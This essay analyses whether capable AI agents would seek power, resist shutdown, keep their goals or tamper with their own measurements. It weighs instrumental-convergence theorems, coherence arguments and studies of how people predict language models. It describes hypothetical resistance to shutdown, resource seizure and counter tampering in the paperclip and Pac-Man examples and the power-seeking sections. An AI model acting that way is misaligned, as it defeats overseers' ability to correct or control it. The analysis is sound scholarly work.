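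Knowing that the machine wants paperclips also doesn't tell an observer how it will treat very small probabilities. Suppose it maximises the expected number of paperclips and can have either 1,000 for certain or a one-in-a-trillion chance of two quadrillion. The gamble is worth 2,000 on average, so the machine takes it and almost certainly gets nothing. Philosophers call this *fanaticism*. If the machine gives even a tiny probability to a physical theory that would allow vastly more paperclips, it might neglect ordinary factories and put all its resources into testing the theory. Its designers could prevent this by capping its utility or making it ignore probabilities below some threshold, and it would still want paperclips. An observer who knows only that it wants paperclips therefore can't say whether to expect steel mills or a huge programme of speculative physics.

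The machine also needs some way to count its paperclips. Omohundro predicted that almost all advanced systems would protect their measuring equipment from corruption. This follows if the machine's utility is the number of paperclips in the world, because a false count adds no paperclips and would lead to worse decisions. But if its utility is the number *shown on the counter*, the easiest plan may be to change the display and stop anybody from resetting it. Only the first machine is a paperclip maximiser as defined earlier. The builders might not know which machine they had made, since either would make paperclips as long as it couldn't change the counter.

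### Counting goals

These forecasts all started from paperclips, but instrumental convergence is supposed to hold for a wide range of goals, including ones nobody has thought of, which is harder to check by going through examples. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves theorems about one part of instrumental convergence, the tendency to seek power. The theorems are about Markov decision processes, which are models with a set of states, actions that move the agent between states, and a *reward function* that gives each state a number. An *optimal policy* is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. Turner and colleagues fixed the environment and asked how many reward functions would make a given action optimal, whereas researchers normally fix the reward function and look for the optimal policy.

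Suppose an agent comes to a fork in a road. The left path leads to state A, and the right path leads to a junction where the agent can choose B, C or D. Whichever state it reaches, it stays there for good. The agent is patient enough to care only about where it ends up, and we give each of the four end states a random value from the same distribution. Each is equally likely to have the highest value, so the right path is best three times in four. This would be true even if the agent had no interest in power and didn't know that the right path gave it more options.

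The proof doesn't depend on any particular distribution. If a set of values makes the left path best, swapping the values of A and B makes the right path best, so every reward function that favours going left has a partner that favours going right. Four different values can be assigned to four states in 24 ways, of which 6 give the highest value to A and 18 give it to one of the others. When Turner and colleagues say that an action is optimal for "most" reward functions, they are counting rearrangements like these. In general, they prove only that at least as many rearrangements favour the action as favour the alternative.

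They define the *power* of a position as, roughly, the average over many reward functions of the best result an agent could achieve from there. If each end state's value is drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the left path has a power of 1/2, and the right path has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws. The position with more power is usually the better choice for most goals, but not always. In one of their counterexamples, a position that can reach three end states has a power of 3/4. Another position can reach only two of those three, by a more direct route, and has a power of 2/3. The second position is still the better choice two times in three, because that is how often it can reach the best of the three end states.

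The result about shutdown comes from treating "switched off" as an end state like A, which the agent can't leave. If staying on leads to many other lasting outcomes, then staying on is optimal under most reward functions. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man. When a ghost catches the player, the game goes to a single "game over" state, while a surviving player can reach thousands of other outcomes. Optimal play therefore tends to avoid the ghosts under most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score.

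As with the factory, the prediction depends on how much the agent cares about future rewards. The shutdown result applies to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited time. At the fork in the road, an agent that cared only about the next state would compare A with the junction, and with random values it would choose left as often as right. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but did not prove, that agents which discount the future only slightly would also tend to accumulate resources.

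The earlier results covered only optimal agents, and real machines are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the results to agents that need not be optimal, provided that changing some setting, such as the reward function, can redirect them towards different outcomes. Suppose that an agent at the fork heads for its favourite end state 70% of the time and otherwise picks one of the two paths at random. It goes right with probability 0.7 × 3/4 + 0.3 × 1/2, or 67.5%, compared with 75% for an optimal agent, so its mistakes weaken the tendency to go right but don't remove it.

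*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues that, for most reward functions, a machine that learns by reward will tend to seek power to the extent that it optimises the function it was trained on. Experiments are needed to find out how far a trained language model does this.

### What the theorems assume about goals

The three-in-four figure depends on drawing the values at random. If designers chose the goal and made A the best state nine times in ten, the left path would be best just as often. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and that people are more likely to use some rearrangements than others. They add that a reward function without bad incentives may be hard to find. They may be right, but counting rearrangements gives no evidence about how hard it is to find one.

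A different objection is that the theorems leave out things an agent might care about. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow grants that a superintelligent agent, Sia, has desires drawn at random, but he lets them be about whole worlds, described in enough detail to include her own choices. Sia might want to calculate digits of π and dislike stopping to seize resources. In this setting, whenever two actions have different expected consequences, her random desires are exactly as likely to favour one as the other. If she has three possible actions, she has at least a one-in-four chance of choosing each, and if she has four, the minimum is one in eight.

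Gallow still finds three biases, one of which is towards actions that leave less to chance. The value of an action with only one possible outcome is a single random draw, which can be very high or very low, while the value of an action with many possible outcomes is an average of several draws and is usually closer to the middle. The best option often has an extreme value, so Sia is more likely to choose an action that leaves less to chance. The effect can be small. In Gallow's illustration with three actions, the probabilities that Sia chooses each one are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

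Sia is also biased towards keeping her desires. Suppose she can keep them and choose later between *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will certainly make her choose *a*. She may value getting *a* with new desires differently from getting *a* with her old ones, so there are three outcomes to compare. She can choose the better of two if she keeps her desires, but gets only the third if she changes them. If the three values are drawn at random from the same distribution, changing is best only when the third outcome has the highest value, which happens one time in three.

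The remaining bias Gallow finds is towards actions that leave more choices for later. His game "Take or Wait?" extends the fork in the road example to more options. Sia is offered a different prize each day, and the game ends when she takes one. With ten prizes, the first is her favourite only one time in ten, so she waits nine times in ten.

Gallow denies that the bias towards later choices is a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which keeps her alive but ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she plays and survives, she gets the same choice again. Only one plan starts with the safe option, and all the others start with roulette. If her random desires are equally likely to favour any of the plans, she will probably choose roulette.

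This is a good counterexample to the claim that a bias towards options always favours staying alive. But it depends on a safe option that ends the game. Outside such games, death is usually what ends an agent's choices, so the same bias would favour survival. Gallow can agree with Turner and colleagues on the mathematics and still disagree about how often real decisions resemble the fork. Turner and colleagues think such forks are reasonably common where actions are irreversible, while Gallow thinks one has to look at the particular decision.

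He also distinguishes between what is useful to have and what is worth pursuing, which people often confuse. A billion dollars would help him achieve his goals, but he isn't at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because he values his time more and would probably fail. Similarly, if Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible, a detour to improve her mind or hoard resources would only delay the milk.

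People sometimes reply that a superintelligence could get resources with so few downsides that they would hardly matter. Gallow answers that a downside is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the downsides are small is assuming something about its desires. This is a fair answer when nobody knows the desires, but it doesn't help with a paperclip maximiser, which measures every downside and benefit in paperclips. More generally, a goal of the form "as much of X as possible" makes matter and energy useful in a way that a random desire does not. If somebody assigned values to worlds at random, a world with a trillion paperclips would be no more likely to score well than a world with three. So resource-seeking could be common among goals people would think of writing down but rare among all possible goals.

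*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises a related difficulty with Bostrom's version, which needs a definition of "promoting" a goal. For a utility maximiser, an action promotes the goal if it raises expected utility compared with the alternative. Bostrom's version would need a different definition for an agent without a utility function.

Gallow largely accepts only one item on Bostrom's list, the forecast that an agent will keep its goal, and that forecast also has critics. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Helena Ward, Jen Semler and their co-author argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goal. Their reason is that an agent that gives up a goal is not failing to pursue a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. They may be right about what rationality requires of agents in general, but a paperclip maximiser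 would still refuse to switch to making staples. Switching goals is itself an action, and the machine would score that action with the utility function it had before the switch.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad says that the argument that AI systems will disempower humanity by seeking power needs a strong version of instrumental convergence, and that none of the leading defences of instrumental convergence establishes this version. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he argued that the leading theorems face five challenges.

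The theorems fall far short of that conclusion. If an agent prefers staying on to being off for three goals out of four, that shows only a preference about its off switch. To disempower humanity, it would also have to want much more power than it has, be able to get it, and find taking it from people better than the alternatives. Turner and colleagues say that they do not yet understand when power-seeking would disempower other agents, and that their results do not prove that a superintelligence would seek power. Thorstad's objection seems correct to me about the theorems. It is weaker against the original paperclip argument, because there we know the goal and can see why more matter would always help, but that argument still depends on the machine being strong enough to take the matter.

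### Would the machine build something stronger than itself?

In *AI and the paperclip problem* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans accepts most of the standard picture but reaches a different forecast. He argues that a paperclip maximiser needs power over people to take their resources, and that acquiring this power uses up resources. He borrows a "jungle model" from the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, in which stronger agents take what they want from weaker ones, so it is dangerous for an agent to create anything stronger than itself.

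Gans assumes that an AI improves itself by rewriting its code, so each improvement amounts to switching on a new AI. To gain more power, the paperclip maximiser would have to switch on an AI devoted to getting power, which would then be stronger than its maker. The maximiser might be unable to control this new AI, just as people worry that they could not control a superintelligence. Because it would understand the danger, the maximiser would not switch the new AI on, which would make people safer. Soares and Fallenstein's work on trusting a smarter successor gives some support to this argument, since they found no general way for a machine to be nearly certain that its successor would be safe.

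The argument is that two parts of the standard forecast can conflict. Omohundro expected machines to improve themselves and to protect their goals, but if improvement puts the goal at risk, the machine has to weigh one against the other. We can at least write down the comparison for a paperclip maximiser. Suppose it expects to make a billion paperclips if it stays as it is, a trillion if it builds a stronger successor that still wants paperclips, and none if the successor wants something else. It does better to build the successor if the chance that the successor will keep the goal is above one in a thousand. If the successor would instead raise output by only a tenth, the machine would need to be about 91% sure that the successor would keep the goal.

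Gans concedes that his optimism fails if AIs can improve without rewriting themselves, or if they can solve the control problem "with perfect confidence". But a maximiser wouldn't need perfect confidence. It will accept a large risk of losing everything if the possible gain is large enough, just as it preferred one chance in a trillion of two quadrillion paperclips to 1,000 for certain. It would hold back from building a successor only if the gain was modest or the successor was very likely to turn on it, and we can't work out either from its goal.

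The machine could also avoid the problem by making exact copies of itself. Each copy would have the same goal and be no smarter than the original, so the machine would have much less reason to treat it as a threat. Even without being smarter, ten thousand copies could acquire a great deal of steel.

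## How far does watching an agent reveal what it will do next?

The forecasts about the paperclip maximiser start from a stated goal. With most agents, people have to work out the goal from what the agent does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called our usual way of doing this the *intentional stance*. You treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

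Watching an agent can help us predict what it will do even if it doesn't have a human-like mind. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. This description helps us guess what bears will do as the climate changes, although nobody knows what goes on in a bear's head. But the bear might instead be acting as if it believed that short days make food scarce. Both descriptions fit every ordinary winter, but they lead to different predictions for a warm one.

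### The player who always loses

Wants are as hard to pin down as beliefs. Imagine a chess player who makes the worst legal move on every turn. Two descriptions fit all of her games:

- She wants to win, and she is wrong about every move.
- She wants to lose, and she is right about every move.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this problem is general. They divide an agent into a reward function, which here scores each action in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, biases and blunders. If we know nothing about the planner, any reward function fits any behaviour, because the planner could produce that behaviour whatever the reward function is.

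Watching the agent for longer doesn't reveal what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so the observer can predict it perfectly and still can't tell what its goal is. The goal starts to matter for prediction when somebody changes the planner. Suppose a teacher could cure the chess player of all her mistakes. She would start winning if she wanted to win, but if she wanted to lose, she had no mistakes to cure and would go on losing. Her goal also matters to anybody who wants to help her, and Armstrong and Mindermann were mainly interested in machines that learn what people want by watching them.

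When several explanations fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. By this measure, some of the simplest explanations are absurd, such as that the player wants nothing and just happens to move like this, or that she wants only to make exactly the moves she makes. Each needs little more than a description of her behaviour, which every explanation has to include in some form.

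A believable account of a real person needs much more detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to specify the size of every such bias. Someone who had written that account as a program could then reverse both the reward function and the planner, so that the person wants the opposite of everything and always chooses what they want least. The behaviour would stay the same and the program would be barely longer, so we can't use simplicity to tell a person's values from their opposite.

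Armstrong and Mindermann prove the part about reversal, given a reasonable choice of programming language. Nobody has a precise definition of "believable", so they can't prove that the believable account is longer than the absurd ones. They offer this as a conjecture, with arguments from psychology.

People nevertheless judge what other people want all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which aims are likely and what counts as a mistake, and that these don't come from observation. For example, most of us assume that a chess player wants to win. Researchers who fit utility functions to language models' choices have to make similar assumptions, which are riskier with an unfamiliar machine than with another person.

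If we assume that an agent never makes mistakes, we can rule out that a player who plays terribly wants to win, but not that she wants to make exactly the moves she makes. To predict what an ideal maximiser will do in new circumstances, an observer therefore also needs to know its utility function, and Bellot and colleagues showed that even this may not be enough.

### A perfect maximiser with unknown beliefs

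The agent has a *world model*, which here means a set of rules for how the things it tracks depend on each other and on hidden factors. It always makes the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model. The observer can't see the model, but has unlimited data on what follows each possible decision, including how much utility the agent gets.

Bellot and colleagues also assume that the agent is *grounded* in the environment where the observer watched it. This means that, for every decision, its world model gives the correct probabilities for everything the observer can measure there. Training might produce something close to this if the agent tries each decision many times and sees the results.

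Bellot and colleagues call the agent *weakly predictable* if, after the environment changes, the observer can rule out at least one decision because some alternative has higher expected utility under every world model that fits the data. The agent is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all decisions but one. When there are only two decisions, the two definitions are equivalent.

They illustrate this with an AI that prescribes one of two treatments, X or Y, and whose utility is the share of patients who recover. There are five equally common types of patient, and nobody can see which type a patient is. After training, doctors consider using the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a level that only types 1 and 4 had before. The table shows which treatment works for each type, first in training and then according to two world models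 the AI might have.

| Type | Already at the fixed blood pressure? | Recovers in training with | Recovers at fixed pressure, model A | Recovers at fixed pressure, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Y only | Y only | Y only |
| 2 | No | Y only | Neither | X only |
| 3 | No | X only | Y only | X only |
| 4 | Yes | Either | Either | Either |
| 5 | No | Neither | Y only | X only |

In training, 40% of patients recover with X and 60% with Y, so the AI prescribes Y. Both models fit everything observable there. Once the second drug fixes blood pressure, model A predicts that 20% will recover with X and 80% with Y, so an AI with that model would still prescribe Y. Model B predicts 80% with X and 40% with Y, so an AI with that model would switch to X. More training data wouldn't show which drug the AI will prescribe, because types 2, 3 and 5 never had the fixed blood pressure in training.

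These are only two of the models that fit the data. The main theorem in the paper covers all of them at once, by comparing the worst case for one decision with the best case for another. In this example, every model that fits the data must give the right results for patients who were already at the fixed blood pressure, since the drug changes nothing for them. It can predict anything for the other patients. So the lowest score a treatment can have assumes that none of those others recover, and the highest assumes that they all do. The observer can rule out a treatment exactly when its highest possible score is below the lowest possible score of the alternative. (If the AI also knows something about the particular patient, the formula adjusts the scores for that.)

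Two patients in five were already at the fixed blood pressure. Both recover with Y, so Y's score is somewhere between 0.4 and 1. One of them recovers with X, so X's score is between 0.2 and 0.8. Bellot and colleagues call the difference between two scores in the AI's own model its *preference gap*, and the data guarantee only these minimum values:

- Y over X: 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4
- X over Y: 0.2 − 1 = −0.8

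The observer could rule out X only if the first number were above zero, and Y only if the second were. Neither number is above zero, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. The observer still learns something from the data, because without data both numbers would be −1.

Prediction gets easier when the new conditions were already common in training. Suppose 90% of patients in training had the fixed blood pressure, and all of these recovered with Y but only a third with X. Y would score at least 0.9 and X at most 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. The observer could be certain that the AI would prescribe Y, even without knowing anything else about its world model.

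Unlike Yampolskiy's argument about unpredictability, this one doesn't depend on the agent being smarter than the observer. The medical AI only has to compare two numbers, but even a genius watching it couldn't predict its choice, because the data don't contain the necessary information. The limit applies to an ideal maximiser with a known utility function. It would also apply to a paperclip maximiser that we had watched run one factory for years, if conditions changed in a way that had never occurred there.

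The example also weakens the idea that we can be sure of the result even when we can't predict the actions. Suppose model A is true but the AI has model B. It prescribes X, expecting 80% of patients to recover, and only 20% do. The AI has still maximised its expected utility, which depends on its beliefs. We can be confident that Deep Blue will win its next game because the rules of chess don't change between games. When conditions change, we need separate evidence that the agent's world model is still right.

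### More information and weaker assumptions

An observer can predict an AI's decisions better with data from more settings. If the AI had also trained on a trial that fixed every patient's blood pressure, and the observer could see the results, the observer could predict its decisions with certainty. Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer can never rule out any decision if the observer and the AI know only that something about blood pressure will change, but not how. Partial information falls in between. In one version of the medical example, hospitals consider using the AI for older patients, 90% of whom have high blood pressure, compared with 40% in training. The guaranteed gaps for Y over X and X over Y are then −0.55 and −1, so the observer still can't rule out either treatment.

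Real agents won't meet these assumptions exactly, and loosening them makes prediction harder. If the AI's probabilities can differ slightly from the true ones, the guaranteed gaps in the original example fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to about −0.55 and −0.88. If the AI chooses the best decision only when it is better by some margin, the observer can't rule anything out without finding a gap larger than that margin. The AI may also have learned to pursue something that is only correlated with recovery. If the AI's measure counts at least 90% of real recoveries as successes, the guaranteed gaps are −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how that measure relates to recovery, both return to −1.

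Behaviour reveals even less about some of an agent's beliefs. On one definition, an AI treats a patient fairly if, according to its world model, the patient would have done equally well as a member of a different group. Bellot and colleagues show that the observed behaviour is always compatible both with perfect fairness in this sense and with a large gap between the two outcomes, so watching the AI cannot establish that it is close to fair.

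All of these limits apply to someone who can observe only the AI's behaviour. If researchers could read its world model, they could work out which treatment it would choose. Bellot and colleagues give this as a reason to design AI systems whose world models people can understand.

### How well people predict language models

When people predict what something will do, they rarely calculate bounds first. They fill in what they haven't seen with assumptions, many of which come from knowing other people. Several experiments have tested how well such assumptions work for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

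Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise from one of a model's answers to another. Each participant estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks. People didn't change their estimate for most pairs of questions chosen at random, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that did change people's minds.

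These generalisations would often have been sensible if they were about a person. Someone who can work out how much of any extra income a household will spend can presumably do basic arithmetic. Llama-2, a model from Meta, answered a question like that about household spending correctly but got a sum wrong. It also kept track of which positions footballers were playing in after several swaps, then failed a nearly identical question.

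Such gaps can make a more capable model worse to use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can only do arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who sees the second model solve a hard calculus problem may trust it with all of mathematics, and get more wrong answers than a user who gives the first model only arithmetic.

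They then compared eight real models with people's expectations, which they predicted using a small program trained on the survey. When right and wrong answers mattered equally, GPT-4 matched expectations best, scoring 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they weighted wrong answers heavily, as for a user who relies on a model only when at least 99% sure of it, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, though the best model, the much smaller Alpaca, scored only slightly higher at 0.392. All eight models are now old, so the differences between their scores are weak evidence about current models.

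Other work found similar mistakes. According to *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expected an AI's abilities to be closely correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that people who read a model's explanations generally overestimated its accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

When a question has a correct answer, people can predict that a good model will probably give it. Predicting a choice that depends on preferences is closer to working out an agent's goal. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) gave 300 people in the United States a set of economic decisions, such as how many of 100 tokens to bet on a 35% chance of tripling the stake. The participants chose for themselves, then predicted the average choice of an AI chatbot acting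 for a human user. The researchers compared these predictions with GPT-4o's choices and paid a bonus for each close guess.

In all nine problems that participants had faced themselves, their average prediction was closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's. Participants also projected their own preferences onto the model, so those who would bet a lot themselves tended to expect it to do the same. Those with more experience of AI did not predict its choices more accurately. In a follow-up, 300 other participants predicted people's choices instead. They projected their own preferences about as much as the first group had, but their predictions were substantially more accurate. People's assumptions about each other seem to work fairly well for predicting people but badly for predicting GPT-4o.

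A newer model might choose more like a person, which would improve people's predictions on average even if they understood AI no better. He et al. expect people's tendency to project their own preferences onto models to last longer. If two people with different tastes each expect the same model to share their tastes, at least one of them is wrong, however good the model is.

They also show, in a mathematical model, that such mistakes can make an improvement in AI harmful. Suppose a user's loss is the square of the distance between the choice made and the best one. He can make a standard choice, with an average loss of 1, or leave the decision to an AI that is always off by 2.1, with a loss of 4.41. He thinks the AI's error is half its true size, so he expects a loss of about 1.10 from using it and makes the standard choice. If the AI improves and is off by only 1.9, he expects a loss of about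 0.90, hands over the decision, and loses 3.61. A user who knew the true error would have made the standard choice both times.

A model's explanations of its own answers may do little to help people predict it. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 volunteers GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions and asked them to predict its answers to altered versions. For example, they might see its answer to "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" and have to predict its answer for a sports car. The volunteers were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation and 63.4% with one, compared with about 50% for random guessing. With an explanation, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

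Hong and Roth count this as a measurable gain in accuracy, but with 28 people it could easily be chance, and confidence rose far more than accuracy did. Accuracy also varied a lot with the kind of change made to the question. When the new question replaced "all" with "some" or made a similar adjustment, people were right more than 80% of the time with or without an explanation. When it reversed something the original question took for granted, they were right 36% of the time without an explanation and 40% with one, both worse than a coin toss. An explanation helped most when it stated a rule that also applied to the new question. Sometimes a persuasive but irrelevant detail led people to abandon a correct prediction.

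Stronger predictors don't necessarily benefit more from these explanations. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested how well five AI models, ranging from the small Gemma-3-12B to Anthropic's Opus 4.8, could predict the behaviour of two Qwen models. The Qwen models' ordinary explanations didn't help the predictors. After extra training, the Qwen models made confident, specific and often wrong claims about what would change their behaviour. These new explanations helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones' predictions worse. Mayne and colleagues had reported a more positive result in 2026, possibly because they used different tasks.

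## Must a capable agent act as though it maximised a utility function?

The paperclip maximiser has a utility function because the people who imagined it gave it one. Humans don't seem to have one, and nobody writes one into a language model. But Yudkowsky and Omohundro have argued that any sufficiently capable agent, however it came to exist, will act as though it had a utility function. If they are right, people can use what they know about ideal maximisers to predict advanced AI of almost any design.

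### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

The argument builds on a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It is about an agent's preferences between *prospects*. A prospect is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, such as a 20% chance of staying dry and an 80% chance of getting wet. The theorem starts from four conditions, called axioms, which the philosopher Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, explains roughly as follows:

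- *Completeness.* The agent can compare any two prospects. It prefers one of them, or it is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity.* If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- *Continuity.* Suppose it prefers A to B and B to C. It would give up a certain B for a gamble between A and C if the chance of A were high enough, and would keep B if the chance of C were high enough.
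- *Independence.* If it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble that gives A or C to a gamble that gives B or C with the same probabilities.

If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, and only then, there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the prospect with the higher expected utility.

Suppose an agent likes tea best, then coffee, then water, and we assign tea a utility of 1 and water a utility of 0. Continuity implies that the agent likes some gamble between tea and water exactly as much as coffee for certain. If that gamble has a 70% chance of tea, coffee has a utility of 0.7. Independence means we can replace coffee with that gamble wherever coffee appears, so the agent values an even chance of coffee or water the same as a 35% chance of tea and a 65% chance of water. It will prefer this to a 30% chance of tea, but not to a 40% chance. These three utilities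 are enough to predict the agent's choice between any two gambles on the three drinks.

The numbers only summarise the agent's preferences, so the agent doesn't have to store them or calculate anything. The theorem also gives no reason to think that real agents satisfy the axioms, or that they would lose anything by violating them. People use money pumps to argue for those claims.

### Paying to go round in circles

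Arbital's *Coherence theorems* repeats an example from Omohundro. Someone prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland. Starting in San Jose, they take a taxi to San Francisco, another to Oakland and a third back to San Jose. If each ride costs $20, they have spent $60 to end up where they started, and they are willing to make the same trip again.

An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little to swap C for B, a little more to swap B for A, and a little more to swap A for C. Philosophers call such a series of offers a *money pump*. The agent could have kept C and its money by refusing every offer, so it has followed a *dominated strategy*, which means that another strategy was better in at least one respect that the agent cares about and worse in none.

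An agent that violates independence can also lose money. Many people choose £1 million for certain over a 10-in-11 chance of £5 million, but many of the same people choose a 10% chance of £5 million over an 11% chance of £1 million. Each option in the second pair is an 11% chance of getting the corresponding option in the first pair, and otherwise nothing, so by independence people should make the same choice both times. The economist Maurice Allais devised the original puzzle of this kind.

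Suppose a lottery has an 89% chance of ending immediately with no prize. If it continues, a switch determines whether the player gets the certain million or the gamble on five million. The switch starts at the certain million. Before the lottery begins, the player faces the second pair of options and pays a penny to move the switch to the gamble. If the lottery continues, she faces the first pair and pays another penny to move it back, so she has paid two pennies for the setting she started with. If the lottery ends early, she has paid a penny for nothing. In both cases, she would have done better to leave the switch alone.

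Bales points out that nobody has found a money pump for continuity. The nearest thing is an agent that would pay a penny to avoid any risk of some terrible outcome, whether the risk is 10%, one in a billion or smaller still. This looks strange, but the agent gets something it values each time it pays. Bales thinks an advanced AI might behave like this if it counted the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. Such an AI wouldn't necessarily be easy to cheat. If a stranger promised it an infinite benefit for £100, it would still have to consider whether the stranger was lying and whether it could put the money to better use.

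### The coherence argument

Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) begins by asking why an AI would care that expected utility is popular with academics. His answer is that it doesn't need to. If it cares about anything at all, it has a reason not to throw that thing away. Preferences are *coherent* if they fit together well enough for one utility function to describe them, and the usual name for this line of reasoning is the *coherence argument*:

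1. If we can't describe an agent's behaviour with a utility function, the agent must be following dominated strategies.
2. A sufficiently capable agent won't follow dominated strategies that people can recognise, because it could recognise them too and stop.
3. So a sufficiently capable agent will look to people like a utility maximiser.

The second premise allows the agent to have flaws too subtle for us to find. Today's best chess programs, which are far stronger than Deep Blue, presumably still make mistakes, but a human player can rarely spot them without another program's help.

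People often go on to conclude that such an agent will pursue its goals as a paperclip maximiser would, by collecting resources and resisting attempts to change it.

### Any behaviour fits some utility function

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that any agent can be described as a perfect utility maximiser. We can list what the agent would do after every possible history of the world, and define a utility function that scores 1 whenever the agent does what is listed and 0 otherwise. The agent then always gets the highest possible score. This works as well for a robot that twitches at random as for a paperclip maximiser, so if all we know about a machine is that it maximises some utility function, we can't predict anything about what it will do.

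The taxi passenger can escape in the same way, by saying that they wanted to see all three cities. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace (2021) gives the example of somebody who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. They have spent money to end up where they began, but nobody would say that the airline had money-pumped them.

These escapes rely on utility functions that depend on the whole history of the world. If utility depended only on where the passenger ended up, the taxi rides would be wasted. But we can't infer from the theorem which kind of utility function an agent has, and people do care about histories. For example, they care whether someone kept a promise, even if the world today would look exactly the same either way.

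Shah also asked people to imagine a machine that could foresee the consequences of its actions with certainty. It would not need probabilities, so the axioms would require little more than a consistent ranking of outcomes. A paperclip maximiser with perfect foresight would be at least as dangerous as one without it, so the danger must come from what it ranks highly, and the theorem does not restrict that.

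Some defenders of the coherence argument reply that Yudkowsky meant only that *if* an agent pursues goals, it must weigh them against each other as a utility maximiser would. He was not trying to prove that capable agents have goals. Shah mostly accepts this version, and thinks the argument works if the agent cares about fairly simple things. But he rejects the inference, which he says he used to hear often, that a superintelligent machine must want something. He thought that a superintelligent expert system, a program that answers questions from a large store of rules and facts, might not want anything.

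So anyone who expects an advanced AI to have goals needs a separate reason, and the way developers train AI systems may provide one. Developers often score a system by the results it achieves. A system that spent its time and money going round in circles would score poorly, and training would change it, even if that behaviour were ideal under some odd utility function. This is a good reply for systems trained that way, but it depends on the training, so it may not apply to every AI. Shah himself thinks people will probably build AI systems that pursue goals, but he argues that the mathematics alone doesn't show this.

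### Pressure on agents that are incoherent inside

Grace thinks Shah's objection proves less than many people suppose. We usually want to know what an AI is likely to do, and a behaviour can be possible for a utility maximiser without being likely. She also points out that an observer may be able to describe an agent's behaviour as coherent even when the agent's actual preferences conflict.

She imagines an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, and accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 a week for a worse membership than the original $5 one. We could invent a utility function that makes this sequence ideal. But if the program just likes gym memberships, better memberships and saving money, and weighs them differently in each comparison, it is losing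 money that it wants to keep and has a reason to change.

The program might notice the waste and correct itself, its makers might correct it, or a less wasteful competitor might replace it. Grace expects such corrections to leave an agent with much the same preferences as before but less conflict between them. If an agent sometimes trades a red ball for ten blue ones and sometimes insists on fifteen, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to start caring about some particular sequence of trades. The agent should also look more as though it is pursuing a goal. A company that changes its chief executive every week, with each undoing the last one's plans, gets less done than a company that keeps any one of them.

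Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure towards coherence is. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent, and we still fail Allais's puzzle. The pressure may not apply to some things at all. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, a summary by AI Impacts, the research group that also published Grace's essay, limits coherence arguments to agents whose own choices could frustrate their preferences. The arguments don't apply to a robot that twitches at random and has no preferences.

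Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, sees a problem with the idea of an agent's real preferences. Grace needs these preferences to be different from the agent's behaviour, since otherwise Shah's construction would make every agent coherent. But she describes a preference as a tendency to act in favour of certain outcomes, which is also behaviour. Ngo says he doesn't know what her claim means for a real agent and doubts that anyone else does, though he doesn't think it is false.

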